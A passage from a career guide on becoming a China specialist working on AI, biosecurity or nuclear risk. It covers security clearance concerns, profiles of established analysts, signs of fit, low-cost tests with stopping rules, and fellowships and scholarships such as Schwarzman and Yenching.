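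Researchers outside government come under suspicion too. According to 80,000 Hours, the law firm Nixon Peabody noticed that investigations of researchers with ties to China rose sharply in early 2025. Defenders of such investigations point to real deception. Ross McKinney, the chief scientific officer of the Association of American Medical Colleges, told Bloomberg that associates in China had instructed some suspected scientists to hide their connections. The resulting loss of trust also harms honest researchers. 80,000 Hours advises Chinese people considering work as China analysts at American think tanks to take the political climate into account, even for jobs that need no clearance. Schneider adds that analysts, particularly women of Chinese descent, risk online harassment.

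### Which choices are hardest to undo

The table starts with the ties likely to do the least harm to someone who may later want a Western government job and ends with those likely to do the most. The order is a judgement based on the rules, decisions and opinions above, since nobody has measured these effects.

| Choice | Documented | Practitioners' opinion | How easily a person can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
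| Short visit | The professor who attended conferences in China got a US clearance | Even a visit might exclude someone from some jobs (80,000 Hours) | Easily, as it need not create lasting ties |
| Recognised degree programme | Guidelines B and C don't list study abroad as a concern, but lasting contacts can count | Recent time in China is a barrier, though less so on a known programme (Schneider) | Partly, as the stay recedes but friendships may continue |
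| Freelance work | Officials resolve doubts against the applicant | Probably worse odds than a recognised programme (Schneider) | With difficulty, as missing records are hard to replace |
| Job at a restricted or state-linked organisation | Foreign government employment is a listed concern | Could hinder clearances and joint projects (80,000 Hours) | Hardly at all, as it stays on a CV |

Details can change the order in the table. A year of freelancing for Reuters, documented by contracts and tax records, may look better than a degree paid for by a Chinese ministry. A marriage can matter more than anything in the table, as it did for the American with Chinese in-laws.

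The cheapest precaution is to keep good records. Transcripts, leases, payslips and the names of people who can confirm each address cost almost nothing to save at the time, and a former landlord in Xi'an may be impossible to find six years later. Before committing to a long stay, a person should also put these questions to one or two employers they might want to join:

- Does the job require a clearance, and at what level?
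- How long have recent recruits waited, and could they do other work in the meantime?
- Has the employer recently hired anyone who had lived in mainland China, and did their clearance come through?
- For British posts, how many years of UK residence are necessary, and do years of study abroad count?
- Would the employer object to the particular university, company or scholarship?
- Is that organisation on a US restricted list now, and can the employer's own staff still travel to China?

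Security or recruitment staff are the best people to ask, because a researcher at the same employer may only know the rules from when they joined. Even a recruiter can't promise the outcome, since the agency that grants the clearance decides each case. But if an employer says that in the past three years it hasn't managed to get clearance for anyone with recent experience of China, a student who hasn't yet paid the deposit for a course in Beijing can still switch to one in Taipei.

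## Who the path suits

Someone who has no trouble with visas or clearances may still be bad at this work, or dislike it. The best evidence on who does well comes from the careers of people who have done it.

### How four people got in

Jeffrey Ding, who writes the ChinAI newsletter, started learning Chinese early. He says in McKinsey Global Institute's *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding* that his family moved from Shanghai to Iowa City when he was three, and that his parents made him go to Chinese school for three hours every weekend. He later majored in Chinese at the University of Iowa. While he was studying international relations at Oxford, the new Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) there advertised for interns and listed Chinese as a preferred skill.

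Ding got the internship and began a report on AI in China. One of his sources was a 500-page book on Chinese AI strategy by the technology company Tencent and a government-affiliated think tank. He emailed translated chapters to colleagues, who liked them, and the emails grew into the newsletter. By April 2019 he was GovAI's China lead, according to TechNode's *China Tech Talk 76 US vs China AI asymmetries with Jeffrey Ding* (2019). He is now an assistant professor at George Washington University.

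Helen Toner, who runs CSET, worked in AI policy before turning to China. Georgetown Tech & Society's profile, *Helen Toner*, lists a degree in chemical engineering and a diploma in languages. She advised policymakers and donors on AI at the foundation Open Philanthropy, then spent nine months in Beijing. In *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), she says she taught herself Chinese for two or three years before going and studied for 20 hours a week while there. Her study in Beijing comes to at most 780 hours, about a third of what American diplomats get. By the end she could hold everyday conversations and roughly follow a conference, but not give a talk.

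Toner was in Beijing when the chance to help start CSET came up. Her knowledge of AI policy probably mattered more than her Chinese, especially as Open Philanthropy, her former employer, was funding the new think tank. She told Wiblin and Harris that she was "in no way qualified to call myself an expert on China". She also doubted that "China specialist" was a career in itself, and advised people to choose an angle such as China's economy or military policy. Even so, her modest knowledge helped her in Washington because most people she dealt with there knew less.

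Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, studied at Harvard, Tsinghua and the University of Hong Kong, according to GovAI's *Brian Tse*. He was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before he turned to AI safety. In The Cognitive Revolution's 2025 interview, *Chinese AI*, he says he started in AI about ten years earlier, while at Tsinghua and at a start-up that made deep-learning hardware. He then became a policy affiliate at GovAI, advised OpenAI around 2019 on how to release early language models, and worked with the Beijing Academy of AI on ethical principles. He founded Concordia AI around the same time. His ability to work in both Chinese and English clearly helped, and he wrote the Chinese version of OpenAI's charter.

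Jordan Schneider started latest. He told The Browser's *Browser Interviews* that he never took a Chinese class at university. He studied history at Yale, worked as a policy analyst and then an economic analyst, and spent a year on medical leave after a concussion in 2016. The next year he moved to Beijing for a free master's degree at Peking University. He looked for clubs with few other foreigners, joined the badminton team and rapped in a student production of *Hamilton*. He recalls that a learner in that position understands perhaps 40% of what is going on.

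Schneider also started ChinaTalk in 2017 and worked for the Chinese video company Kuaishou. By March 2021 he was covering Chinese technology for the research firm Rhodium Group (Schneider 2021). He had gone from beginner's Chinese to a professional research job in less than four years, but he already had experience as an analyst.

### The people these stories leave out

Three of these four people had ties to GovAI within a few years of one another, so their careers reflect that small research centre's demand for people who knew China as much as their own qualities. They also started early. Schneider recalled in a 2025 ChinaTalk interview that the combination of China, emerging technology and national security was not a front-page topic when he started the newsletter in 2017 or when CSET opened in 2019. A graduate who started a newsletter like Ding's today would compete with many established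 ones, including his. All four made their names in technology, so their careers offer little guidance to someone interested in pathogens or nuclear weapons.

The larger problem is that all four succeeded. Suppose 200 students start newsletters about China and five get jobs as a result. All five can truthfully recommend starting a newsletter, but a reader who hears only from them won't learn that it didn't work for the other 195.

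Schneider gives much the same warning in ChinaTalk's *Policy*, the 2025 revision of his career guide. He tells beginners to discount all advice heavily, including his own, because most people recommend the path they took, and miserable people recommend the opposite. 80,000 Hours' advice has a similar weakness. The unnamed expert who researched careers for its 2018 guide had studied at Tsinghua and the University of Hong Kong, and had worked for J.P. Morgan and an AI start-up in Beijing. That description fits Tse, who co-wrote the guide.

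People who give up on a career rarely write guides to it, but in a comment under the ChinaTalk guide, a journalist who spent 20 years in China described many people who loved the country and stayed so long that they struggled to build a career anywhere else. According to the journalist, employers at home said they wanted knowledge of China but really wanted another skill, with China knowledge as an addition. American employers also rewarded contacts in the United States more than they admitted. The journalist suggested going to China early, then returning home to get a degree or a job and some seniority before going back to China.

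This is one person's impression, and the journalist stayed in the field and had a long career in China. But it fits what Schneider and Toner say about having a second field. Schneider also advises anyone considering a doctorate to talk to people who dropped out of one. A beginner could likewise ask a think tank's former research assistants what they do now and why they left.

### Signs of fit

80,000 Hours looks for people who come from China, have spent a lot of time there or are "really obsessively interested" in it. It also looks for social skills, good judgement and prudence. The charity can't have tested these criteria against many results, because there are so few people to judge by. Most people believe they have good judgement, so what they have already done is a better guide than their own opinion.

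**They study China when nobody asks them to.** Schneider thinks policy research probably won't suit students who don't enjoy researching and writing about subjects they choose themselves and don't make time for it, because such work is the best part of a junior job. This is his judgement, but Toner's years of self-study and Ding's emails are consistent with it. Schneider's own late start shows that the interest doesn't have to begin in childhood.

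Competitiveness can look like interest in China. The analyst Emily Weinstein writes in the ChinaTalk guide that early in her career she stayed up late watching events streamed from Beijing so she could be the first to post about them. She tried to have an opinion on everything and ended up exhausted. Following one Chinese subject for a year without an audience is better evidence of real interest.

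**They finish dull documents.** Ding likes what he calls "unsexy AI", and he translated an article about how a Chinese company used computer vision to inspect knives on a production line. He told McKinsey Global Institute that leading Chinese manufacturers had defect rates of about 1%, compared with 0.2–0.3% for similar products in countries such as Germany and South Korea. He thinks details like this help explain why China's leaders want AI so much, since they need higher productivity as the workforce shrinks. Even with machine translation, someone still has to recognize that such articles are worth reading. The evidence for this sign is that analysts spend much of their time on such material.

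**They are at ease in another culture and know how little they know.** Foreigners who learn some Chinese get a lot of praise in China because people expect so little of them. The analyst David Fishman warns in the ChinaTalk guide that this praise makes it easy to overestimate one's knowledge, especially after a specialised degree. Compliments are therefore a poor sign of ability. A better sign is that Chinese friends or colleagues regularly correct someone's account of China, and the person revises it.

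Humility has the best evidence of these traits, at least for forecasting, because experts who doubted themselves did better in Tetlock's study. The evidence for the value of cultural ease is mainly advisers' judgement and experiences like Schneider's.

**The path suits people who are discreet.** They have probably kept a colleague's confidence, or delayed publishing something because it might help someone do harm. 80,000 Hours stresses caution about publishing because open publication can spread dangerous uses of AI and intensify an AI race. The same caution applies to research on pathogens.

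How much discretion a person needs depends on the job. In 2019 Toner was posting in support of protesters in Hong Kong, although she knew it might make a Chinese visa harder to get. She told Wiblin and Harris that people who want to spend a lot of time in China, or with Chinese experts, will probably have to censor themselves much more. She didn't expect such work to be a large part of her career, so she thought staying silent wasn't worth it. Someone who organises unofficial dialogues could reasonably decide that it is, and a person who couldn't bear to stay silent would be better suited to another role.

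**They can disagree with colleagues and still work with them.** In a 2025 interview with Wiblin, Toner said that "China bad" had been one of the few things people in American policy could agree on. A proposal that hurt China could therefore win support even if its backers were unclear about its aim. 80,000 Hours warns of "influence by osmosis", in which people absorb their colleagues' hostility towards the other country. The same could happen to a foreigner in Beijing whose colleagues all distrust Washington.

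The charity also wants people who care about everyone equally, an attitude it has found rare in foreign policy because the field often focuses on national interest. A good sign, beyond enjoying arguments, is having argued for a minority view at work while explaining the majority's reasons fairly and keeping colleagues' trust. This sign also rests on advisers' judgement, but analysts do face pressure from employers. The analyst Kelsey Broderick says in the ChinaTalk guide that a government will use an analyst's work to support its China policy, while a company will use it to find room for business. Applicants should decide beforehand which of those uses they could accept.

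### Where citizenship matters

Citizenship matters less than many applicants might expect. 80,000 Hours says there are few strict requirements outside jobs that need a security clearance. It bases this on its staff's impressions, not on hiring data.

Chinese citizenship matters most in work close to the Chinese government. That includes AI governance research at Chinese universities and think tanks, because of their official ties. A foreigner may be able to visit these institutions or write a paper with their researchers, but can't count on a career advising a Chinese ministry.

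Nationality matters least in research on cooperation between China and the West, and in translation. Groups that work on cooperation often benefit from having members of several nationalities. A translator of any nationality needs excellent command of both languages and some knowledge of the subject.

Technical jobs in China fall somewhere in between. In October 2025 China launched the K visa, which lets foreign scientists and engineers work there more flexibly and for longer. Visa holders still need good Chinese, and foreign scientists in China have said that fitting into the local culture is hard.

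Chinese heritage, as distinct from Chinese citizenship, can help with language and trust, but someone who grew up in Toronto won't automatically know how a ministry in Beijing works.

### Five starting points

The table gives a first guess for each group. The right alternative for any one person is the best other job they could realistically get.

| Starting point | Most suitable roles | Main obstacle | Best alternative to compare |
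|---|---|---|---|
| Western humanities or social science student without Chinese | Policy analyst with a second field | Years of language study before a scarce junior job | AI or biosecurity policy at home |
| Technical researcher without Chinese | Safety research with Chinese partners | Time taken from research | The same research without a China focus |
| Bilingual person of Chinese heritage in the West | Research on cooperation; translation; advising a Western AI company | Few full-time posts, and suspicion of family ties | The same field without a China role |
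| Chinese citizen, at home or abroad | At home, safety research or policy advice; abroad, research on cooperation | At home, employers' priorities; abroad, visas and suspicion | Technical safety research, or earning to give |
| Mid-career policy professional | Existing specialism applied to China | Little time to learn the language | Staying in the same field |

**The humanities student** is the person 80,000 Hours had most in mind for this path. They should choose a second field early, because without one this starting point is the riskiest of the five. A history student who learns about nuclear arms control alongside Chinese will have something to offer an employer who doesn't need another general commentator on Beijing.

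**The technical researcher** gives up the most by switching completely. To work at a Chinese company or university laboratory, they should first publish in leading AI venues and gain experience at a major safety organisation or technology company, wherever it is. 80,000 Hours suggests that senior researchers could join any well-resourced Chinese laboratory and start a safety project there. Most other researchers would do better to stay where they are and find one Chinese collaborator. A biologist can do the same from a Western biosecurity organisation. Both should ask whether the collaboration would do more good than the research it would replace.

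**A bilingual person in the West** can skip most of the language study. Research groups such as GovAI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk would suit someone who can propose a project and run it with little direction. 80,000 Hours isn't sure how many full-time China staff such groups can support, so the first job may be contract work. American and British AI companies rarely advertise China policy roles, but someone already working at one may be able to create one.

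Knowing the language is only a start. Ding, who left Shanghai at three, still needed a degree in Chinese and a great deal of reading for his early work. People in this group who want a government job also need to consider how officials will treat relatives in China. Some may prefer to work on AI or pandemics without becoming the office's China expert, which is a good reason to choose that work instead.

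**Chinese citizens living in China** can take jobs that are closed to almost everyone else. Graduates of Peking, Tsinghua and Renmin universities have the best chance of getting the most influential think-tank posts. Tencent and Alibaba also have research institutes that discuss policy with officials and the public. 80,000 Hours points to the field epidemiology training programme at China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention for work on pandemics, and to a centre built jointly by the Chinese and US governments, which can train about 2,000 people a year, for work on nuclear security.

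A technical degree isn't always necessary. Kwan Yee Ng, a senior programme manager at Concordia AI, has a background in international relations, with degrees from the London School of Economics and Peking University. According to Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China*, she also helped write an international scientific report on AI safety.

The main obstacle for Chinese citizens working at home is that employers have other priorities. An adviser at an AI company may struggle to make changes that would reduce profits until a serious incident gets the leadership's attention. Citizens with high earning potential could do more good as donors than as junior advisers, because some Chinese charities, research and scholarships can accept money only from citizens.

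80,000 Hours advises **Chinese citizens abroad** to start by volunteering or interning with an organisation that works on these risks. They can then advise colleagues who already trust them. The main alternative is technical safety research, where employers care more about publications than about knowledge of China. Keeping in touch with former classmates and teachers is useful for anyone who hopes to return, since American contacts won't help much with a think tank in Beijing.

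**Mid-career professionals** have the least need to start again. They can take on more China work gradually and return to other subjects if it doesn't suit them. Gerard DiPippo, a former CIA analyst, writes in the ChinaTalk guide that the agency seems to want expertise in subjects such as economics and technology more than regional expertise, partly because regional knowledge is easier to learn on the job.

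That is one person's impression of one agency, but the same reasoning applies to a diplomat who has spent ten years negotiating missile limits with Russia. They know how inspections work and which promises are hard to verify, so they could contribute through an interpreter to a dialogue with Chinese experts within months. They would still need a colleague who reads Chinese and will tell them when they wrongly assume that China is like Russia.

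## Cheap ways to test interest and ability

A diplomat who already negotiates arms control can test their fit by taking on one China assignment. Most people can't do that, but they can try small pieces of the work in their spare time. 80,000 Hours suggests that people who are unsure of their interest study in China for a month or do a short project. They can try several cheaper tests first.

### What makes a test informative

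A test is useful if people who would do well in the job usually get a different result from people who wouldn't. Suppose 30% of the students curious about China work would be good at it. The pass rates below are invented to show the difference between a weak test and a better one.

| Test | Good fits who pass | Poor fits who pass | Chance of being a good fit after passing | Chance after failing |
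|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoying a beginners' Chinese class | 90% | 80% | 33% | 18% |
| Writing a policy memo that an expert finds useful | 80% | 30% | 53% | 11% |

Almost everyone enjoys the class, so enjoying it raises the chance only from 30% to 33%. The memo is a better test because it resembles the job and someone competent judges it. Language classes offer company, an encouraging teacher and visible progress every week, whereas an analyst may spend a day alone with a dull document and find nothing new in it. Many people who love travelling in China would hate that. A simple way to distinguish liking the work from loving the travel is to ask, after each session of reading or writing, whether one would have continued for another half hour if nobody would ever see the result.

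It also helps to write down a stopping rule before starting, with a date and a number, because people who have put in 50 hours can easily find a reason to put in 50 more. If people write three memos and count only the best, 66% of poor fits will pass at least once, assuming the attempts are independent. A pass then raises the chance of being a good fit to only 39%, compared with 53% for a single attempt. People improve with practice, so a second attempt is fair if they decided beforehand to allow one and to count the later result.

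Analysts now use AI models to translate and search, so a realistic test should allow that. But the person should work out the argument and write the first draft alone, or the expert will be judging the model's work. A model can then check the draft for mistakes, so the expert can focus on the harder question of whether they would rely on this person's work.

### Six tests, starting with the cheapest

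| Test | Time | Cost | What it tests | Continue if | Stop or change course if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow one policy story | 8–10 hours | Free | Curiosity | They keep following it the next week | They have to force themselves to open the second newsletter |
| Compare two translations and write a memo | 8–12 hours | Free | Patience with documents; clear advice | A competent reader could act on the memo | They would be glad never to write another |
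| Take Mandarin lessons | 20–30 hours, plus practice | $200–900 | Willingness to practise | They practise most days and improve | They skip more than a third of the planned practice |
| Publish a short analysis | 20–25 hours | Up to $100 | Usefulness to practitioners | At least one practitioner would read another | Both find basic errors, even after a revision |
| Do a research project or part-time fellowship | 30–250 hours | Usually free | Staying with one question | The supervisor would work with them again | They finish it but don't want another |
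| Study in China or Taiwan | One month | $1,500–1,700 in Beijing at old prices, plus travel | Living and working there | They keep up their analysis while abroad | They enjoy only the travel |

The thresholds are suggestions, since nobody has followed people through these tests to see who later succeeded.

One way to test interest and ability is to follow a news story about China. *China x AI Reference List* (Wagner, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), an annotated reading list, is a good starting point. It includes Concordia AI's newsletter, ChinAI and Sinocism, which covers general Chinese news four times a week. One suitable story is China's proposed AI law. Two groups of Chinese scholars have published drafts, and one group had reached its third version by 2025, but neither comes from the government. After a weekend's reading, a beginner should be able to explain who wrote each draft and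 what would have to happen before either became law.

A slightly harder version also tests judgement. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, held a session on AI, and the DigiChina project published short interpretations by several scholars. A beginner can read the official summary in translation, write down what seems important, and then compare their notes with the scholars' interpretations.

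People interested in biology can use ETO Scout, which collects Chinese commentary on technology, summarises it in English and sends updates on subjects they choose. Someone interested in nuclear weapons could follow how Chinese experts respond to the Pentagon's next estimate of China's arsenal.

Wagner and colleagues based their list on readings for a six-week discussion group on AI and China in 2023. Joining a similar group is a good test of whether someone stays interested enough to keep doing the reading. They also warn readers who don't know Chinese or haven't lived in China against forming very strong views from a few sources, and against trusting any sentence that begins "China does".

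**Comparing translations.** China's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021) suits this test because it is about six pages long and has two English versions. CSET, an American think tank, published one. The other is by Yi Zeng, a Chinese AI researcher who, according to 80,000 Hours, sits on the government's expert committee on AI governance, which issued the norms.

The tester marks every place where the versions differ about what someone must do or who must do it, picks the three differences that matter most, and asks an AI model to explain the original Chinese. They then write one page for a particular reader, such as the head of a Western laboratory who wants to cite the norms in a proposal to a Chinese partner. A lecturer in Chinese politics, or anyone who has written for policymakers, can check four things:

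- whether the memo names the right issuing body
- whether it is correct about the norms' legal force
- whether it separates facts from guesses
- whether the reader could act on its advice

**Taking Mandarin lessons.** In May 2026, italki compared the prices of five tutoring platforms, including its own, which it ranked first. Its lessons start at $4. Most tutors on Preply charge $10–30 an hour, Verbling's average is $26, and Wyzant's tutors charge $35–100 or more. Readers can check the prices on the other sites. Twenty-five hours at Verbling's average would cost $650. italki recommends three short lessons a week over one long lesson every two weeks.

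Early trouble with tones is a poor reason to stop, because nearly everyone can expect some progress. *Training Children to Perceive Non-native Lexical Tones* describes an earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues in which American adults practised telling the four Mandarin tones apart in eight sessions over two weeks. Their accuracy rose by 21%, and the improvement was still there six months later. In *The effects of high versus low talker variability and individual aptitude*, beginners also got better at hearing and pronouncing tones, although those with more aptitude did better on most tasks.

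Twenty-five hours of Chinese tutoring is about 1% of the class time that American diplomats get for Chinese. That is too little to show how good a student's Chinese will become, but enough to show whether they practise between lessons. The student's own tutor is a poor judge of progress because tutors want to keep their students. A fairer check is to record a two-minute talk after five lessons and another on the same subject after 20, then ask a tutor who has never met the student which recording came later. If that tutor can't tell, the student should change method before deciding anything about the career.

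One test is to publish something short. Someone who reads Chinese can translate and annotate two or three pages that have no English version, and others can write 800 words using existing translations. They should then ask two practitioners for criticism, one who knows China and one who knows the other field the piece covers. "Which claim here would you not rely on?" is easier to answer honestly than "Is this any good?", which tends to get a polite answer.

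Many practitioners won't reply to an email asking for criticism of a piece, and their silence isn't evidence about its quality. If each has a one-in-three chance of replying, emailing six people gives a 65% chance of at least two answers, and emailing ten gives 90%. Anyone worried about putting their name to an opinion on China can still get criticism by sending the piece privately. For a first piece on pathogens or AI misuse, writing about policy and leaving out technical details is safer.

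**Doing a research project or fellowship.** Several programmes offer supervision, mostly part-time. In December 2026 their dates were as follows:

- SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, pairs people with mentors for three-month remote projects of 5–20 hours a week and doesn't require research experience. Its spring 2026 round had more than 130 projects, about 45 of them in policy and governance, and included biosecurity for the first time. Applications closed on 14 January, so anyone hoping for a spring 2027 place should check the dates now.
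- Future Impact Group has offered projects of 5–10 hours a week with supervisors from organisations such as the Safe AI Forum, which runs the scientists' dialogues on AI safety. For the winter 2025 round, andpurpose.world listed a minimum of eight hours and no restriction on where applicants live.
- The policy organisation INHR advertised a remote post of 5–8 hours a week in *Research Fellow, AI Policy*, with a deadline of 5 January 2026 and a chance of involvement in international dialogues.
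- The three-month programme in *Fellowship, Oxford China Policy Lab* is the closest match to this career, but it is open only to Oxford graduate students and affiliated researchers. Applications for the 2026 group closed in November 2025.
- The fellowship in IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* starts with two weeks in Washington from 22 February. IAPS is the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.
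- GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* brings people to London from 18 January to 9 April to research a question of their choice. At 40 hours a week that would come to about 480 hours, so it makes more sense after the cheaper tests.

Rejection from programmes like SPAR is weak evidence about ability. SPAR's most popular project in autumn 2025 drew 249 applications, according to its *Advice for applying*. If that project had three places, it would have rejected nearly 99% of applicants, including many who could have done the work. SPAR suggests applying to less popular projects that need a skill the applicant already has, such as law or a particular programming language.

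Few of the projects concern China, so some people will do better to design their own and find someone to read two drafts. *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers*, a CSET report that 80,000 Hours recommends, is one source of questions. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a project done as a short "sprint", examines how China's political incentives might make the AI treaty proposed in *A Narrow Path* succeed or fail. It focuses on China because other researchers had tended to treat the countries that might sign as abstract and interchangeable. A beginner could do the same for one clause of a treaty in about 30 hours.

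**Studying abroad for a month.** This is the most expensive test and the easiest to misread. 80,000 Hours describes university language courses with three hours of classes each morning, or about 60 hours in a month. That is less than 3% of a diplomat's course, so the trip is mainly a test of living there. The Beijing prices in the table date from around 2018, so anyone planning a trip will need current quotes. 80,000 Hours says it may be able to help people find funding.

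The student could also test their analysis skills during the free afternoons by writing one page a week about a Chinese policy and showing it to a Chinese classmate to see how much needs correcting. Writing all four pages would teach them more about the career than the classes alone. Taipei is a good place to test language study and daily life, though not life under the mainland's institutions. Anyone who may want a government job should ask the employer about the trip first, since even a short visit might count against them for some posts.

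### Tests for people who already speak Chinese

Fluent speakers can skip the Mandarin lessons and start with Chinese sources, such as the weekly AI governance newsletter from a Tsinghua University institute. They are more likely to be unsure whether they like research, whether they like policy work, or whether the risk is as serious as others believe.

People can test whether research suits them by spending one evening correcting an AI translation of a short document and two evenings explaining why the document matters. If they enjoy only the first evening, translation may suit them better than analysis. 80,000 Hours warns that full-time translation jobs specialising in AI safety could be hard to find, so it makes sense to look for contract work before leaving another job.

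People who can program could also try evaluating a Chinese AI safety benchmark. In 2025 Jeffrey Ding checked in his newsletter whether developers had abandoned three such benchmarks. A programmer could run one of these on a small open model and write a page on which dangers it doesn't measure. A safety researcher should then read the page, because seeing what a benchmark's score leaves out takes more skill than running it.

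Policy work involves more persuasion. A bilingual person in the West can turn their analysis into a one-page recommendation for a particular official, then ask someone who has worked in that kind of office what would happen to it. In China, they could write a comment on a draft AI standard and show it to an engineer who has helped write one. *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship* describes a longer test, a part-time Federation of American Scientists programme that pays $5,000 and helps people put a policy idea into practice. Applications for the current round, which runs until 28 February 2027, closed in September, so newcomers would have to wait for another.

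Someone who doubts that AI poses a catastrophic risk should settle that before spending months on the career. They can spend ten hours reading the best arguments on both sides, summarise each side in half a page, and ask a believer and a sceptic whether they recognise their own views. If the danger still seems remote, they could repeat the exercise for pandemics or nuclear war, or choose work that doesn't depend on AI being dangerous. Social scientists who know politics but little about AI could look out for a second round of the training advertised in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Call for Applications* (2026). The first round offered 15–20 fellows monthly online sessions and a programme-funded conference in October 2026.

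### A 12-week plan for one student

Nora is a hypothetical second-year biology student who speaks no Chinese and is considering working on Chinese biosecurity policy. She has ten hours a week to test the idea, starting on Monday 11 January 2027. She pays her tutor $20 an hour, the middle of Preply's usual range.

| Weeks | Work | Hours | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4, to 7 February | Policy story (10), memo (12), Mandarin lessons (8) and practice (10) | 40 | $160 |
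| 5–8, to 7 March | Short analysis (22), lessons (8) and practice (10) | 40 | $280 |
| 9–12, to 4 April | Research project (22), lessons (8) and practice (10) | 40 | $160 |
| Total | | 120 | $600 |

The middle period costs more because Nora pays a second tutor $20 to compare her recordings and sets aside $100 to pay a graduate student for criticism in case no practitioner volunteers.

She writes her rules on 10 January. To pass the first decision point, she must do the planned reading in at least three weeks out of four and want to choose another document when she finishes, and a lecturer must approve at least three of the four points on the memo checklist. For the second decision point, she finishes her analysis by 21 February and emails it to five biosecurity researchers and five China analysts. She asks them which claim they would not rely on and whether they would read another piece by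 her.

| Decision point | Result | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Interested, and the memo passes | Start the short analysis |
| 7 February | Interested, but the memo fails | Rewrite it once within a week; stop if it fails again |
| 7 February | The memo passes, but she was bored | Try biosecurity policy without China |
| 7 February | She enjoyed only the Mandarin | Keep the lessons as a hobby and drop the rest |
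| 7 March | Readers from both fields want more | Research a question that one of them suggests |
| 7 March | Only the biosecurity researcher wants more | Use the project to study how Chinese biosafety bodies work |
| 7 March | Only the China analyst wants more | Do a biosecurity project first and return to China later |
| 7 March | Neither wants more | Spend the last 40 hours trying other work |
| 7 March | Too few people reply | Pay the graduate student and decide two weeks later |

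If Nora stops on 7 February, she will have spent 40 hours and $160. Suppose four in ten students like her stop then, and half of the rest stop on 7 March. The average student would spend 76 hours and $376, instead of 120 hours and $600, because the cheapest tests come first.

Nora may pass and still be better at the laboratory work she does for part of every week. So on both dates she should ask herself whether she would rather start another memo or another experiment, and ask her biology supervisor how good she is at the experiments.

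If the project also goes well, she can apply for a part-time fellowship and spend a month in Taiwan or China in the summer. If she learns in April that she likes the work but not the language, she can look for a biosecurity job where a colleague reads the Chinese.

### Checking again after one or two years

Twelve weeks can show that someone dislikes the work, but they can't show that the person will become an authority. For that, Nora can use the four signs that 80,000 Hours hopes to see after one to two years, which for her means between January 2028 and January 2029. She has to adapt them because she is still a student:

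- **A network:** two or three people in China who would answer a question from her, and whom she could help in return.
- **Something impressive:** an analysis that a specialist has used. Near-fluency is out of reach at her pace.
- **A stable job:** an internship or research assistant's post in which she keeps learning about China.
- **Knowledge of a global problem:** a biosecurity researcher who trusts her to review a draft.

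The charity also advises people to ask for feedback on their performance from colleagues or from people who understand the country very well. Nora could go back to the two practitioners from March 2027 with her latest piece and ask what has improved.

The charity doesn't set a pass mark. A reasonable rule would be to stop if she has one sign or none after two years, and otherwise to work on whatever is missing. The lack of a job needs more thought than the other gaps, because there are so few junior posts. If employers keep interviewing her and then choose someone slightly more experienced, she may only need more time or a different kind of employer. If none of 20 applications leads to an interview, she should ask a recruiter why before spending another year on this path.

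## Larger commitments and backup options

A year in Beijing costs far more than Nora's 12 weeks of tests, even with a full scholarship, because the student gives up a year's earnings. Before committing, a person can imagine losing access to China the month after they finish, and try to name an employer who would still value what they had done. If they can't, a different degree or thesis subject may be enough to give them a backup option. Someone who hires for jobs unrelated to China can judge that option better than the programme's recruiters.

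### Seven options compared

| Option | Length | Cost or funding | Selectivity | Worth outside China work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwarzman Scholars, Tsinghua University | 10 months | Full funding | About 2.5% of applicants | A well-known name and an international network |
| Yenching Academy, Peking University | One year, or two for about half the class | Full funding | About 120 places a year | A research degree from a famous university |
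| Master's degree in a second field | 1–2 years | From no tuition to tens of thousands of dollars a year | Varies by university | High, if it leads to a profession |
| Master's degree in China studies | 1–2 years | Similar | Varies by university | Research and writing, but no profession |
| Language year in Taiwan | 9–12 months | Savings or a scholarship | Low for classes, higher for scholarships | Little, unless the job uses Chinese |
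| General policy job with a China portfolio | A year or more | Pays a salary | High | High, since the work continues without China |
| Company work in China | A year or more | Pays a salary, often lower than at home | Depends on nationality and skills | Depends on the role |

**Schwarzman Scholars** received just over 5,800 applications for the class that started in August 2026, interviewed close to 400 people and chose 150, so nearly four in ten interviewees got in (Schwarzman Scholars, 2026). Students are 22 to 28 years old, and about half come straight from college (Tully, 2026, *Blackstone’s Steve Schwarzman built a program to teach young leaders about China*). They take short courses on leadership, global affairs and China, write a thesis, and study Mandarin if they aren't native speakers.

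Schwarzman Scholars next accepts applications from Americans and most other foreigners between April and September 2027, for a start in August 2028. Chinese citizens apply between March and May. Anyone who decides on this route now needs a good plan for the next 20 months and, given the low odds of admission, for the years after that too.

**Yenching.** The Yenching Academy scholarship covers tuition, housing, a monthly stipend, fieldwork and one return trip. Applicants need letters from two professors in their intended field, which are harder to get for people who left university years ago. Foreign applicants had until 30 November 2026 to apply for 2027. Former Chinese citizens must also prove that they have given up their Chinese nationality and have held a foreign one for several years.

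Yenching Academy admitted 124 people in 2026, 96 of them from abroad, but its announcement doesn't give the number of applicants (Yenching Academy, 2026). According to Georgetown University's *Yenching Scholarship*, scholars can get support for a second year to finish their thesis. 80,000 Hours notes that Yenching offers more humanities courses than Schwarzman. Yenching is probably better for someone who wants a substantial piece of research to show employers, and Schwarzman for someone who wants contacts in many professions.

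Few people get either scholarship, but there are other ways to study in China. 80,000 Hours says that about 20% of American students in China are Schwarzman Scholars, but that figure is probably out of date. Americans make up 40% of each class, or about 60 people, and the US embassy counted 1,104 American students in the country, which would make the share about 5%.

**Degrees.** 80,000 Hours singles out economics and machine learning as subjects that keep options open. Most German public universities charge no tuition, while an American master's degree can cost tens of thousands of dollars a year, so it makes sense to compare countries as well as subjects. Students who want both a policy degree and time in China can apply for the dual degree offered by Johns Hopkins and Tsinghua universities.

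A China studies degree gives students more time for language and history. But Schneider describes researchers who fear being stranded on an academic "Galapagos" of area studies and force their work into other disciplines. Students can reduce that risk by taking statistics or public health courses and writing a thesis that a biosecurity or AI employer would want to read.

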